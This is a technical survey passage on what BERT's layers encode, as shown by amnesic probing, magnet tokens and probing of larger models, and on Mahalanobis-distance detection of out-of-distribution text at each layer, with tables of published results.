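A layer can contain information that the rest of the network does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by deleting a property from BERT-base's vectors and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words.

To remove part-of-speech information from the vectors, they trained a linear classifier to predict part of speech. They then projected every vector onto the directions that the classifier ignored, so it could no longer make useful predictions. A new classifier could still find some part-of-speech information in the remaining directions, so they repeated the two steps until no new classifier beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They then had BERT predict the words from the resulting vectors. Because removing any directions does some damage, they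 also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

The table gives the results for the last layer when BERT could see every word. Before any deletion, it predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words predicted without the property | Words predicted without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
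| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could identify phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more harm than deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many random ones did almost as much harm.

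Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe reads a property and how much deleting that property affects BERT. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because they tested only six properties and removed very different numbers of directions for each. The phrase boundaries still show that a probe can read a property at a layer where BERT doesn't use it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers.

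They also deleted properties from one intermediate layer at a time and let the remaining layers run normally. The results depended on whether the word BERT had to predict was masked. When it was, deleting part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, entity type at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. This resembles a progression from low-level to high-level properties, although entities come before phrases, the reverse of the order that Tenney and colleagues found. When the word was visible, deleting part of speech or entity type did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 and 31 points respectively. A detector reads text with every word visible, and in that condition these two properties have no layer order.

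Later layers can sometimes rebuild deleted information. When Elazar's group left the words visible and removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored 6 to 13 points below their normal accuracy. Removing it from a higher layer left them 17 to 46 points below. When the words were masked, the early layers mattered most. After a deletion at layer 2, probes on all later layers scored between 33% and 42%, little better than always guessing the most common tag. The method deletes only information that a linear classifier can find, so some of the rebuilt information may have been present all along in another form.

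Another way to test whether models use what probes find is to compare probe scores with the models' command of grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a small error. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The accuracy of the probes' syntax trees did not clearly predict the models' scores, either on the whole collection or on individual grammatical phenomena. This is a serious problem for using probes to rank models by their knowledge of grammar. But the study compared models with each other, so it doesn't show whether the layers within a model differ.

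There is some evidence that layer matters for behaviour. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to find the layers at which different parts of a syntax tree become readable. In BERT, the links inside small phrases such as "the brilliant architect" appeared at lower layers than the links between the main verb and its subject or object. The study then tested verb agreement in sentences such as "the senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When BERT-base made errors, the main verb's links tended to form at a lower layer than when it answered correctly. BERT-large showed the opposite pattern. However, each model made fewer than 20 errors in 1,000 items, so the link between layer and errors is tentative.

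Whether BERT uses a property matters little for detection, because a distance depends on what the vectors contain. An unusual phrase structure would affect the distance even if no later layer used it. The amnesic results would matter more for predicting when BERT will make mistakes.

### Whether the order depends on the measure

The previous results put part of speech in several different places in the same 12-layer model.

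| Method, applied to BERT-base | Where part of speech is located |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on one layer | layer 6 or 8, depending on the texts |
| Expected layer, approximated from the same accuracies | 1.8 |
| Deletion, with the predicted word masked | around layer 3, and layer 12 |
| Deletion, with every word visible | layer 11 |

A claim that BERT processes part of speech "early" is therefore true by some of these methods and false by others.

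Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the work of Jawahar's and Tenney's groups and concluded that a pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". They built a new probe, GridLoc, which takes account of a token's position in the sentence, the round of training and the random seed as well as the layer. With it they found stronger regularities than the ones linked to depth. They concluded that layers alone are too simple an explanation for BERT's linguistic structure.

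This objection refutes the claim that properties appear in a fixed order, each in its own layer or group of layers. Many of the differences between layers that supported this order were small. The objection is weaker against the larger differences. For example, a change of seed is unlikely to explain why the upper layers lose information about sentence length.

If token position matters as much as Niu and colleagues suggest, it should also affect how a detector summarizes a text, because mean pooling weakens any pattern that depends on position, whichever layer it comes from.

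### What a review of 337 articles found

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntax in transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and today's chatbots. Of these, 56 used probes and reported where in the network syntax was easiest to read, most often the middle layers. Most described syntactic information as stronger in these layers but not exclusive to them. Graichen and colleagues add that researchers drew the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently, so the count is approximate.

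The studies that agree are also less independent than they may appear. BERT accounts for 30 percent of the results in the review, and BERT and its variants together for 58 percent. A weakness shared by the probes would affect many of the studies at once. Of the 147 articles that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, though this figure may be inflated because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. The success rate was similar for every kind of syntax, whereas tests of the models' behaviour found clear differences. For example, models did better on agreement than on most phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe is not a reliable measure of how well a model represents or uses syntax.

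Only 19 percent of the work used interventions, such as deleting information from a layer.

### Evidence without probes

Penn, a co-author of the 2022 critique, later took part in a study that supports a version of the layer order without using probes. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, looked at how the lengths of a text's token vectors relate to their directions. For a token with vector *u*, they calculated the cosine similarity between *u* and the vector *v* of every token in the text. They then fitted a straight line to predict each vector's length:

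‖*v*‖ ≈ *a* + *b* · cos(*u*, *v*)

If the line fits well, they call the token a magnet, and they measure its strength by *R*², the share of variance the line explains. Vectors that point the same way as *u* tend to be short when *b* is negative, which makes the token a "repelling" magnet, and long when *b* is positive, which makes it an "attracting" one. In BERT's early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the", "was" and the full stop. Strong magnets were rare in the middle layers, and attracting ones dominated the late layers.

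To find out whether magnets matter, the researchers fine-tuned BERT for part-of-speech tagging and, separately, for deciding whether a text is positive or negative. In each test, they chose one layer, replaced every strong magnet's vector there with zeros, and ran the later layers as usual. As a control, they zeroed the vectors of an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

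| Layer | Magnets deleted | Tagging, without magnets | Tagging, without random tokens | Sentiment, without magnets | Sentiment, without random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repelling | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| 2 | repelling | 11.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| 3 | repelling | 42.7 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| 10 | attracting | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| 11 | attracting | 94.9 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 |
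| 12 | attracting | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

The study's main result is that deleting early magnets cuts tagging accuracy from 91 percent to below 10, but this is true only of layer 1. The 91 percent baseline is also uncertain. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn give the undamaged accuracy as 91.5 percent for tagging and 94.9 percent for sentiment, but tagging accuracy is still 94.9 percent after the deletions at layers 10 and 11, so the two baselines are probably swapped.

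The tagger has to label every token, including those whose vectors were replaced with zeros, so losing those tokens must explain some of the drop in accuracy. It can't explain all of it, because deletion alone would reduce accuracy to 6.8 percent only if about 93 percent of the tokens were gone. The control deletes just as many tokens and still leaves 74 percent of the tags correct, which would be impossible with so little of the text left. The tagger must therefore have mislabeled many of the surviving tokens too.

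The reason is less clear. Function words may carry much of the evidence about their neighbours, since "the" usually means that a noun is coming. But special tokens such as [CLS] can also be magnets. If the procedure deletes them in nearly every sentence, while the random control deletes them only occasionally, some of the damage may come from losing these tokens rather than from anything to do with syntax. A better test would keep the special tokens and score only the tokens that remain after deletion.

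The comparison with sentiment also depends on the layer. At layer 1, deleting magnets removes about three quarters of the sentiment model's advantage over guessing, so this layer matters for both tasks. Layers 2 and 3 are better evidence for a specific link to syntax, because deleting magnets there makes tagging accuracy collapse while sentiment accuracy stays above 80 percent.

The late-layer results are harder to interpret. Deleting attracting magnets hurts sentiment much more than deleting random tokens. But the strongest magnets in Liu, Srinivasan and Penn's examples include words such as "stunning" and "exceptional", so deleting them removes much of the evidence for the answer. They avoided this problem in a third task, question answering, by not deleting tokens, because the answer itself would disappear. Tagging accuracy at layers 10 and 11 is identical to four digits in both conditions.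 The tagging model probably had few or no strong attracting magnets at these layers. If so, almost nothing was deleted, and the result isn't evidence that late layers are unimportant for syntax.

The experiment therefore provides moderate evidence that early layers matter for part of speech, and weaker evidence that late layers matter particularly for meaning. The description of the magnets is more useful for detecting unusual inputs, because it shows that the arrangement of BERT's vectors changes with depth and that we can see this change without training a classifier on labelled examples.

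### Newer and larger models

Some of the patterns extend beyond BERT. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn also found that function words act as repelling magnets in the early layers of GPT-2 and of small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. But the exact sequence does not always carry over. *Derivational Probing* found that in GPT-2, small phrases and the main structure of the sentence became readable at about the same layers, rather than one after the other as in BERT.

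Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. They tested for each word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified inflection with roughly 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer of every type of model. Accuracy for the lexeme began at 80 to 100 percent and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders such as BERT.

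Li and Subramani also used control tasks. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, so memorizing words can't explain most of the result. Selectivity for the lexeme was close to zero, which they interpret as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations. A simpler explanation, related to Pimentel's criticism, is that the real task also consists largely of recognizing a word form and remembering its label, since "walked" nearly always has the lexeme "walk". The real and control tasks then measure almost the same ability, so we should expect a difference near zero. The decline with depth still shows that word identity becomes harder to read.

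The best evidence on sentence structure and meaning comes from Acevedo, Laio and Baroni's *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026). They studied DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, and found similar results in smaller models. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "the weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "a clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

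Their measure of similarity tests whether sentences with vectors close together have partners whose vectors are also close together. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Sentences with the same structure scored above 0.7 at every layer when their token vectors were placed side by side. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their score fell clearly only at the last layer.

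They then removed each kind of information. Averaging the vectors *s* of sentences with the same structure gives a syntax centroid *S*, in which the differences in meaning mostly cancel out. To remove syntax from a sentence vector *x*, they subtracted the part of it that points along *S*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*S* / ‖*S*‖²) *S*

The meaning centroid came from translations of the sentence into six languages. Removing the syntax centroid cut the accuracy of a probe for the part-of-speech sequence from 85 to 10 percent, while removing the meaning centroid left it at 85. A sentence's paraphrase was among the three nearest candidates 85 percent of the time before either centroid was removed, 66 percent without the meaning centroid, and 90 percent without the syntax centroid. The neighbour scores separated syntax from meaning less cleanly, because removing syntax also made paraphrases less similar.

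So syntax and meaning have different profiles in a very large model, but they don't exactly follow the old order, in which syntax was mainly in the middle layers and meaning was at the top. Syntax is prominent from the first layers onwards, and meaning is strongest in the middle layers. All the sentences had at most ten words, so longer texts might behave differently.

When Acevedo and colleagues averaged the token vectors (mean pooling) instead of placing them side by side, the similarity of sentences with the same structure fell at every layer, though it stayed above 0.4. The similarity of paraphrases rose. Averaging discards word order, so it favours meaning over structure. A detector's pooling method can therefore change which properties its distances respond to, just as the choice of layer can.

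### What a detector needs from the layers

For detection, Premise 1 only has to establish that the layers differ enough for a text to look unusual at one and ordinary at another. It doesn't have to establish that the layers form a pipeline, which would require each property to have its own stage, the stages to follow a fixed order, and each stage to use the results of the one before.

By that standard, the evidence is good for some properties and poor for others. Word identity is strongest near the bottom and fades with depth, most of all in encoders like BERT, so unusual vocabulary should be easiest to detect in the lower layers. Information about similarity of meaning increases towards the middle layers of large decoders, so an unusual topic may be easier to detect there, although BERT could differ. Inflection can be read from almost every layer and sentence structure from a wide range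 of them, so a detector would gain little information about either from reading one more layer.

These gradual changes distinguish the bottom of the network from the centre, and perhaps the centre from the top, but they give little reason to expect layer 6 to reveal something that layers 5 and 7 miss. Premise 1 is therefore a stronger reason to monitor several widely spaced layers than to monitor all twelve.

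## Measuring how far an input lies from normal at one layer

A detector judges how unusual a text is at one layer by comparing the text's vector with the vectors of many normal texts, called reference texts. The simplest comparison is the straight-line distance to the average reference vector. This works poorly when the reference vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, which Mahalanobis distance corrects for.

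### From Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance

Let *z* be the new text's vector at the chosen layer, either its [CLS] vector or the mean of its token vectors. The centre of the *n* reference texts is the mean of their vectors:

*μ* = [*z*(1) + … + *z*(*n*)] / *n*

Euclidean distance, ‖*z* − *μ*‖, is the straight-line distance from this centre. A difference of 1 counts equally in every direction, whether normal texts vary widely in that direction or hardly at all.

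Mahalanobis distance also uses the covariance matrix *C*, the average over all reference texts of (*z*(*i*) − *μ*)(*z*(*i*) − *μ*)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each of the 768 numbers, and its other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. The squared distance is:

*d*²(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, each with a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4, so they usually rise and fall together. Input A differs from the mean by (3, 3) and input B by (3, −3). Both have a Euclidean distance of √18, or about 4.24. The squared Mahalanobis distances are:

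A: (5 × 9 − 8 × 9 + 5 × 9) / 9 = 2

B: (5 × 9 + 8 × 9 + 5 × 9) / 9 = 18

Checking each number separately wouldn't distinguish the inputs, because in both inputs each number is 3 away from its mean. B is unusual because one number is high while the other is low.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use an equivalent formula that makes the scaling easier to see. It measures the text's position along the principal components, which are directions in which the reference data vary without correlation:

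*d*² = *y*(1)²/*λ*(1) + … + *y*(*D*)²/*λ*(*D*)

Here *y*(*i*) is the text's distance from the mean along direction *i*, *λ*(*i*) is the variance of the reference texts along that direction, and *D* is the number of dimensions. In the example, the variance is 9 in the direction where both numbers rise together and 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A's squared distance is therefore 18/9 = 2, and B's is 18/1 = 18.

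### The link to probability

If the vectors of normal texts follow a Gaussian distribution with mean *μ* and covariance *C*, the probability density at *z* is:

*p*(*z*) = exp(−*d*²/2) / √[(2π)^*D* det *C*]

Taking the logarithm and rearranging gives:

*d*²(*z*) = −2 log *p*(*z*) − [*D* log(2π) + log det *C*]

The part in square brackets is the same for every text at a given layer, so ranking texts by squared Mahalanobis distance also ranks them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian. In the two-dimensional example, about 37 percent of normal inputs would lie at least as far out as A, but only one in 8,100 would lie at least as far out as B.

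The constant differs between layers because *C* does. This difference affects layerwise surprisal, which is −log *p*(*z*) computed at each layer. Squared Mahalanobis distance has the same average over the reference texts at every layer (768 in BERT-base).

### Why scaling matters in BERT

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that BERT's token vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing equally in all directions, a property called anisotropy. The paper measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which would be zero if the directions were uniform. This average was generally larger in higher layers, though it was much smaller in the last layer than in the second-to-last.

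The vectors may lie in a narrow cone only because they share a large offset, which disappears when we subtract the mean. A narrow cone therefore doesn't by itself make Euclidean distance unsuitable. Unequal variance is a more serious problem, and it remains after we subtract the mean.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured this problem on 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. At each layer, they removed the number with the highest variance and calculated how much of the variation in the original Euclidean distances the other 767 numbers explained. In BERT, these numbers explained at least 97 percent at layers 0 to 8, 76 percent at layer 10 and 43 percent at layer 11, where Euclidean distances therefore depend largely on one number. At layer 12, the figure was 99 percent.

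Across the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested, these dominant numbers responded particularly to full stops or to the first position in the input. A Euclidean detector at layer 11 might therefore react more to punctuation than to meaning. They compared single tokens, so averages over whole texts may be less distorted.

A simple remedy is standardized Euclidean distance, which divides each number by its standard deviation to reduce the influence of a dominant number. It ignores correlations, however, so it would still give inputs A and B the same score. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both unequal variance and correlation.

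### One centre or one for each class

The formula above is the label-free form, which has one mean for all reference texts. If the texts have class labels, such as the intents of requests to a digital assistant, a detector can instead compute a mean *μ*(*c*) for each class and use the distance to the nearest one:

*d*²(*z*) = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*z* − *μ*(*c*))ᵀ *W*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*(*c*))

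The matrix *W* is the covariance of the reference texts around their own class means, and all classes share it.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two forms can disagree. Suppose banking requests cluster around −5 and an equal number of travel requests around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A request at 0 resembles neither group, but the overall mean is 0, so the label-free form gives it a squared distance of 0, the most normal score possible, while the class-wise form gives it 25.

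The difference between the two forms can be much smaller in high-dimensional data. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained an image classifier on ten classes of photos and used it to detect pictures of house numbers. Both forms had an AUROC of 93.92, compared with 89.33 for Euclidean distance. The directions with the lowest variance accounted for most of this performance. The class-wise form reached 94.05 without the nine highest-variance directions and 88.09 with only those nine.

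### Results on requests to digital assistants

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of the class-wise form on transformers. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and other models to classify requests from three datasets, then used the models' vectors to detect requests outside the known intents. Their main baseline was softmax confidence, which flags requests the classifier is unsure about. The table gives their averages over ten runs on CLINC150.

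| Model and score | AUROC | Normal requests flagged when 95% of unusual ones are caught | Unusual requests accepted when 95% of normal ones are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, softmax | 91.5 | 31.7 | 43.9 |
| BERT-base, Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 97.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance reduced both error rates by about 40 percent compared with softmax confidence. It also beat the baseline on the other two datasets, although results on SNIPS, which has only seven intents, varied widely depending on which intents the researchers held out as unusual.

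All variants of Mahalanobis distance did far better than Euclidean distance. The label-free form came close to the class-wise form and lost less performance with fewer reference texts. The geometry of the fine-tuned model may explain why. The means of the 150 intents were almost at right angles, and requests lay close to the mean of their own intent. Normal requests therefore mostly occupied about 150 directions, while unusual ones stood out in the remaining directions, where class means make little difference. Frozen RoBERTa didn't show this pattern.

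Some of the errors came from the labels. The dataset counts "give me the weather forecast for today" as unusual, although weather is one of its normal intents. Other errors show a weakness of the method. The detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because it was close to the normal intent of sending a text message.

### Texts close to the normal ones

These results depend heavily on fine-tuning. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports that the class-wise form reached an AUROC of 97.92 on CLINC150 with fine-tuned BERT but only 75.48 with frozen BERT.

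They attribute such failures to the many directions in which normal and unusual inputs look alike, which obscure the few in which they differ. Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the label-free squared distance from the class-wise one. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two terms nearly cancel. The result corresponds to a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the reference texts as a whole. It raised the AUROC to 91.98 with frozen BERT but barely changed it after fine-tuning, where it was 97.62. It needs class labels, so a detector that has only unlabelled normal texts can't use it.

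In one of Ren's image experiments, the useful differences were in the 120 directions with the highest variance, the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found. The results probably differ because the two groups tested different types of unusual input. Kamoi and Kobayashi used house numbers, which look very different from ordinary photos, whereas Ren's group compared photos of some everyday objects with photos of others.

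A designer therefore can't solve the problem by always discarding the same directions. When Li and colleagues kept the 32 directions that best suited one set of unusual images, detection improved for that set but worsened for two others.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found a similar contrast between distant and nearby texts using vectors from RoBERTa's second-to-last layer. With newsgroup posts as the normal texts, the class-wise distance on the frozen model detected texts from seven other collections with an AUROC of 99.0 or higher. When the normal and unusual texts came from different categories of one news collection, AUROC was 55.0 with the frozen model and 87.7 after fine-tuning.

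The frozen vectors still contained useful information in the harder test. A nearest-neighbour method, which scales vectors to equal length and measures the distance to a nearby reference text, reached 81.6 with the same frozen model. Much of the failure therefore came from how the detector measured distance.

### How many reference texts the method needs

BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. The differences between *n* texts and their mean span at most *n* − 1 directions. The estimated variance is zero in every other direction, so the formula would divide by zero. A label-free detector therefore needs at least 769 reference texts to invert the matrix. The class-wise form needs at least 768 plus the number of classes, or 918 for the 150 intents of CLINC150.

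The estimate can be poor even with enough texts to invert the matrix. If the vectors are exactly Gaussian, the average squared distance of a new normal text is *D*(*n* + 1)/(*n* − *D* − 2). The table applies this formula to BERT-base.

| Reference texts | Average *d*² of the reference texts | Average *d*² of new normal texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 3,342 |
| 5,000 | 768 | 908 |
| 15,000 | 768 | 810 |

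Setting the threshold on the reference texts themselves would therefore cause too many false alarms, even with 15,000 texts. Using separate normal texts instead fixes the false-alarm rate, but errors in the estimated covariance still make unusual texts harder to detect.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, tested Mahalanobis distance in a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and two normal classes. With 1,000 examples per class, its AUROC was about 50, no better than guessing, while a method based on how densely points are packed around an input stayed above 80. This is an extreme case, because 2,000 examples around two class means span at most 1,998 directions, so the covariance matrix has no true inverse. With 10,000 examples per class, Mahalanobis distance came close to the density-based method.

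Simpler distances need fewer estimates, but they discard information about how the numbers vary. Maciejewski and colleagues compared several on image classifiers and found that none was consistently best. In one test, Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 87.4 and the class-wise Mahalanobis distance had 78.2. In another, the scores were 75.2 and 81.8.

### When the Gaussian fits badly

A detector can use Mahalanobis distance without assuming that the data are Gaussian, as long as it sets its threshold from real normal texts. But if a Gaussian fits the data badly, the distance may rank texts in the wrong order.

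In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found this problem in image classifiers whose vectors varied much more in length than they would under a Gaussian. In one such model, images with short vectors had low distances whether they were normal or not. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of normal images, the detector also accepted 58.2 percent of unusual ones. For another classifier, whose vector lengths fit the Gaussian better, the figure was 31.3 percent. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 models.

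Mean pooling could cause a similar problem for text. If the tokens in a text varied independently, an average over 5 tokens would have four times the variance of an average over 20. Short normal texts would then tend to lie farther from the centre than long ones, and a single covariance matrix would fit neither group well. Real tokens aren't independent, so the size of this effect in BERT would have to be measured. Other detectors, such as the one-class SVM, learn a boundary around the normal data without assuming a Gaussian, but they would still use the same averaged vectors.

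### Odd tokens lost in the average

Mean pooling can also hide a single strange token. If one token in a 20-token text lies 10 standard deviations from normal in one direction, it moves the text's average by only 0.5 token-level standard deviations. If tokens vary independently, this adds 5 to the averaged vector's squared Mahalanobis distance, compared with 100 for the token measured alone. An increase of 5 is small compared with the spread of squared distances among normal texts in BERT-base, which have a standard deviation of about 39.

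The method of Hofmann and colleagues, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with learned attention pooling. It starts from the fact that squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions *w*. For each direction, AP-OOD computes a separate weighted average of the tokens, in which token *s* has the weight:

exp(*β* *w*·*z*(*s*)) / [exp(*β* *w*·*z*(1)) + … + exp(*β* *w*·*z*(*S*))]

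*S* is the number of tokens. Tokens that point strongly along *w* get more weight, so one odd token can dominate the average for that direction. AP-OOD pools all the reference tokens in the same way to get the normal value for each direction, then adds up the squared differences between the input's values and the normal ones. It learns the directions from normal texts by making their distances small, with a penalty that stops *w* from shrinking to zero. If *β* is 0, every token has equal weight. If there are also as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

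Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, which they used to summarize BBC news articles. The unusual texts were Reddit posts, casual dialogues, and articles from two other news collections. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal texts, AP-OOD also accepted 4.67 percent of unusual ones on average. The best competing method accepted 27.84 percent, and mean-pooled Mahalanobis distance accepted 39.69 percent. The gain was largest on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where Mahalanobis distance accepted 92.16 percent and AP-OOD accepted 12.88 percent.

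On a translation model, the improvement was much smaller, a drop from 80.49 to 75.25 percent with vectors from the encoder. The benefit of token-level pooling can therefore be large, but it depends on the task, and these results don't show how much it would help BERT.

### Harm, error and intent

A large distance means that a text's vector is unlike those of the reference texts, not that the text is harmful or that the model will handle it incorrectly. If the reference texts are a bank's usual requests, a harmless question about a celebrity's age may be far from them, and a harmful request in ordinary banking language may be close.

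*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats error detection as a separate task from out-of-distribution detection. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model gets right, and an ideal error monitor would reject everything outside that set. Two models trained for the same task can make different mistakes, so each would need its own monitor, even if the definition of a normal text stayed the same.

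The image experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi also suggests that unusualness and error can depend on different information. A classifier was 94.1 percent accurate using only the nine highest-variance directions and 20.5 percent accurate using the other 503. Yet those 503 directions worked best for detecting unusual images.

Intent is even harder to detect, because the distance depends only on the text. If an account holder and a thief both type "move money from savings to checking", the model produces the same vectors for both, so the distance is the same at every layer.

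## Which layer reacts to which kind of unusual input

A large distance at one layer indicates that a text is unusual, but not in what way. If premise 3 is right, the distance should grow most at the layers that represent the unusual property. The most direct test is to change one property of a sentence and measure the distance at every layer.

### Changing one word at a time

In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran this test on the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fitted a Gaussian at each layer, from 0 to 12, to the vectors of all the tokens in ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of English from many genres. They used about 1,000 sentences, or roughly 15,000 tokens, because accuracy stopped improving at that point.

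The surprisal of a token at a given layer is −log *p*, where *p* is the Gaussian's density at the token's vector. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum over its *n* tokens. Since −log *p* is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant *K* for the layer, the sum is:

*S*(sentence) = ½ × [*d*²(1) + … + *d*²(*n*)] + *n* × *K*

If two sentences have the same number of tokens, the constants cancel, and the difference in surprisal is half the difference in total squared distance.

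Each test item is a pair, an ordinary sentence *s* and an odd version *s*′ that usually differs in one word. The surprisal gap summarizes a whole set of pairs at one layer:

surprisal gap = mean of [*S*(*s*′) − *S*(*s*)] / standard deviation of [*S*(*s*′) − *S*(*s*)]

Suppose the differences in four pairs are 30, 10, 50 and −10. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is about 22.4, so the gap is 20/22.4, or about 0.89. Multiplying all the surprisals by ten would leave the gap unchanged, so we can compare layers with very different scales. If the differences follow a Gaussian, a gap of 1 means that the odd sentence has the higher surprisal in 84 percent of pairs, and a gap of 0 means 50 percent.

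Li and colleagues used 12 sets of pairs, three of them generated from templates in BLiMP and nine taken from experiments on human readers. They sorted the sets into three kinds of oddity:

- A morphosyntactic anomaly is a word in the wrong form, as in "the cats won't eating the food".
- A semantic anomaly breaks a verb's requirements for its subject or object, as in "the cats won't bake the food".
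- A commonsense anomaly describes something possible but atypical, as in "prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime", where the ordinary version has "defendants".

The first two examples come from the same ordinary sentence, so a difference between them can't come from its topic or length.

### The pattern in RoBERTa, and its exceptions

In RoBERTa, morphosyntactic anomalies produced a clear surprisal gap from layer 3 or 4 upwards, while semantic anomalies mostly did so only from about layer 9. For commonsense anomalies, the gap stayed near zero at every layer. Premise 3 predicts this kind of pattern, which also resembles the order in which Tenney and colleagues found syntax and meaning.

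However, the pattern didn't appear in BERT or XLNet, whose surprisal gaps responded only to morphosyntactic anomalies. This matters because most of the probing evidence comes from BERT. Jawahar and colleagues found that a probe detected randomly replaced nouns and verbs best at BERT's layer 12, yet BERT's distances hardly respond to semantically wrong words at any layer.

RoBERTa's own results also include an exception. The semantic set that includes "the pilot amazed the airplane" produced a gap in the early layers, as the morphosyntactic sets did. Li and colleagues therefore caution that the real dividing line may not be between syntax and semantics. They point to a precedent in brain research, where early studies linked one electrical response to semantic anomalies and another to syntactic ones, but later experiments found exceptions.

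The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method prefers the ordinary sentence. The distance columns use each model's most accurate layer on BLiMP, which was layer 9 for BERT and layer 11 for RoBERTa. In the last column, the changed word is masked and RoBERTa predicts it from the rest of the sentence. An asterisk marks results no better than guessing.

| Kind | Ordinary / odd version | Pairs | BERT distance | RoBERTa distance | RoBERTa word prediction |
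|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphosyntactic | casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 2,000 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Morphosyntactic | that grocery store / stores | 2,000 | 97.0 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| Morphosyntactic | cats won't eat / eating | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Semantic | respected by some waitresses / picture | 2,000 | 64.4 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Semantic | pilot flew / amazed the airplane | 70 | 72.7 | 93.2 | 95.5 |
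| Semantic | hamster explored / entertained a backpack | 30 | 55.6* | 94.4 | 100 |
| Semantic | cats won't eat / bake | 90 | 68.1 | 84.1 | 100 |
| Semantic | plane landed / laughed on the runway | 90 | 52.8* | 90.6 | 98.1 |
| Commonsense | hamster explored / lifted a backpack | 30 | 60.0* | 75.0 | 45.0* |
| Commonsense | "Checkmate": good at chess / monopoly | 34 | 45.8* | 58.3* | 87.5 |
| Commonsense | waitress served customer / the reverse | 44 | 59.1* | 43.2* | – |
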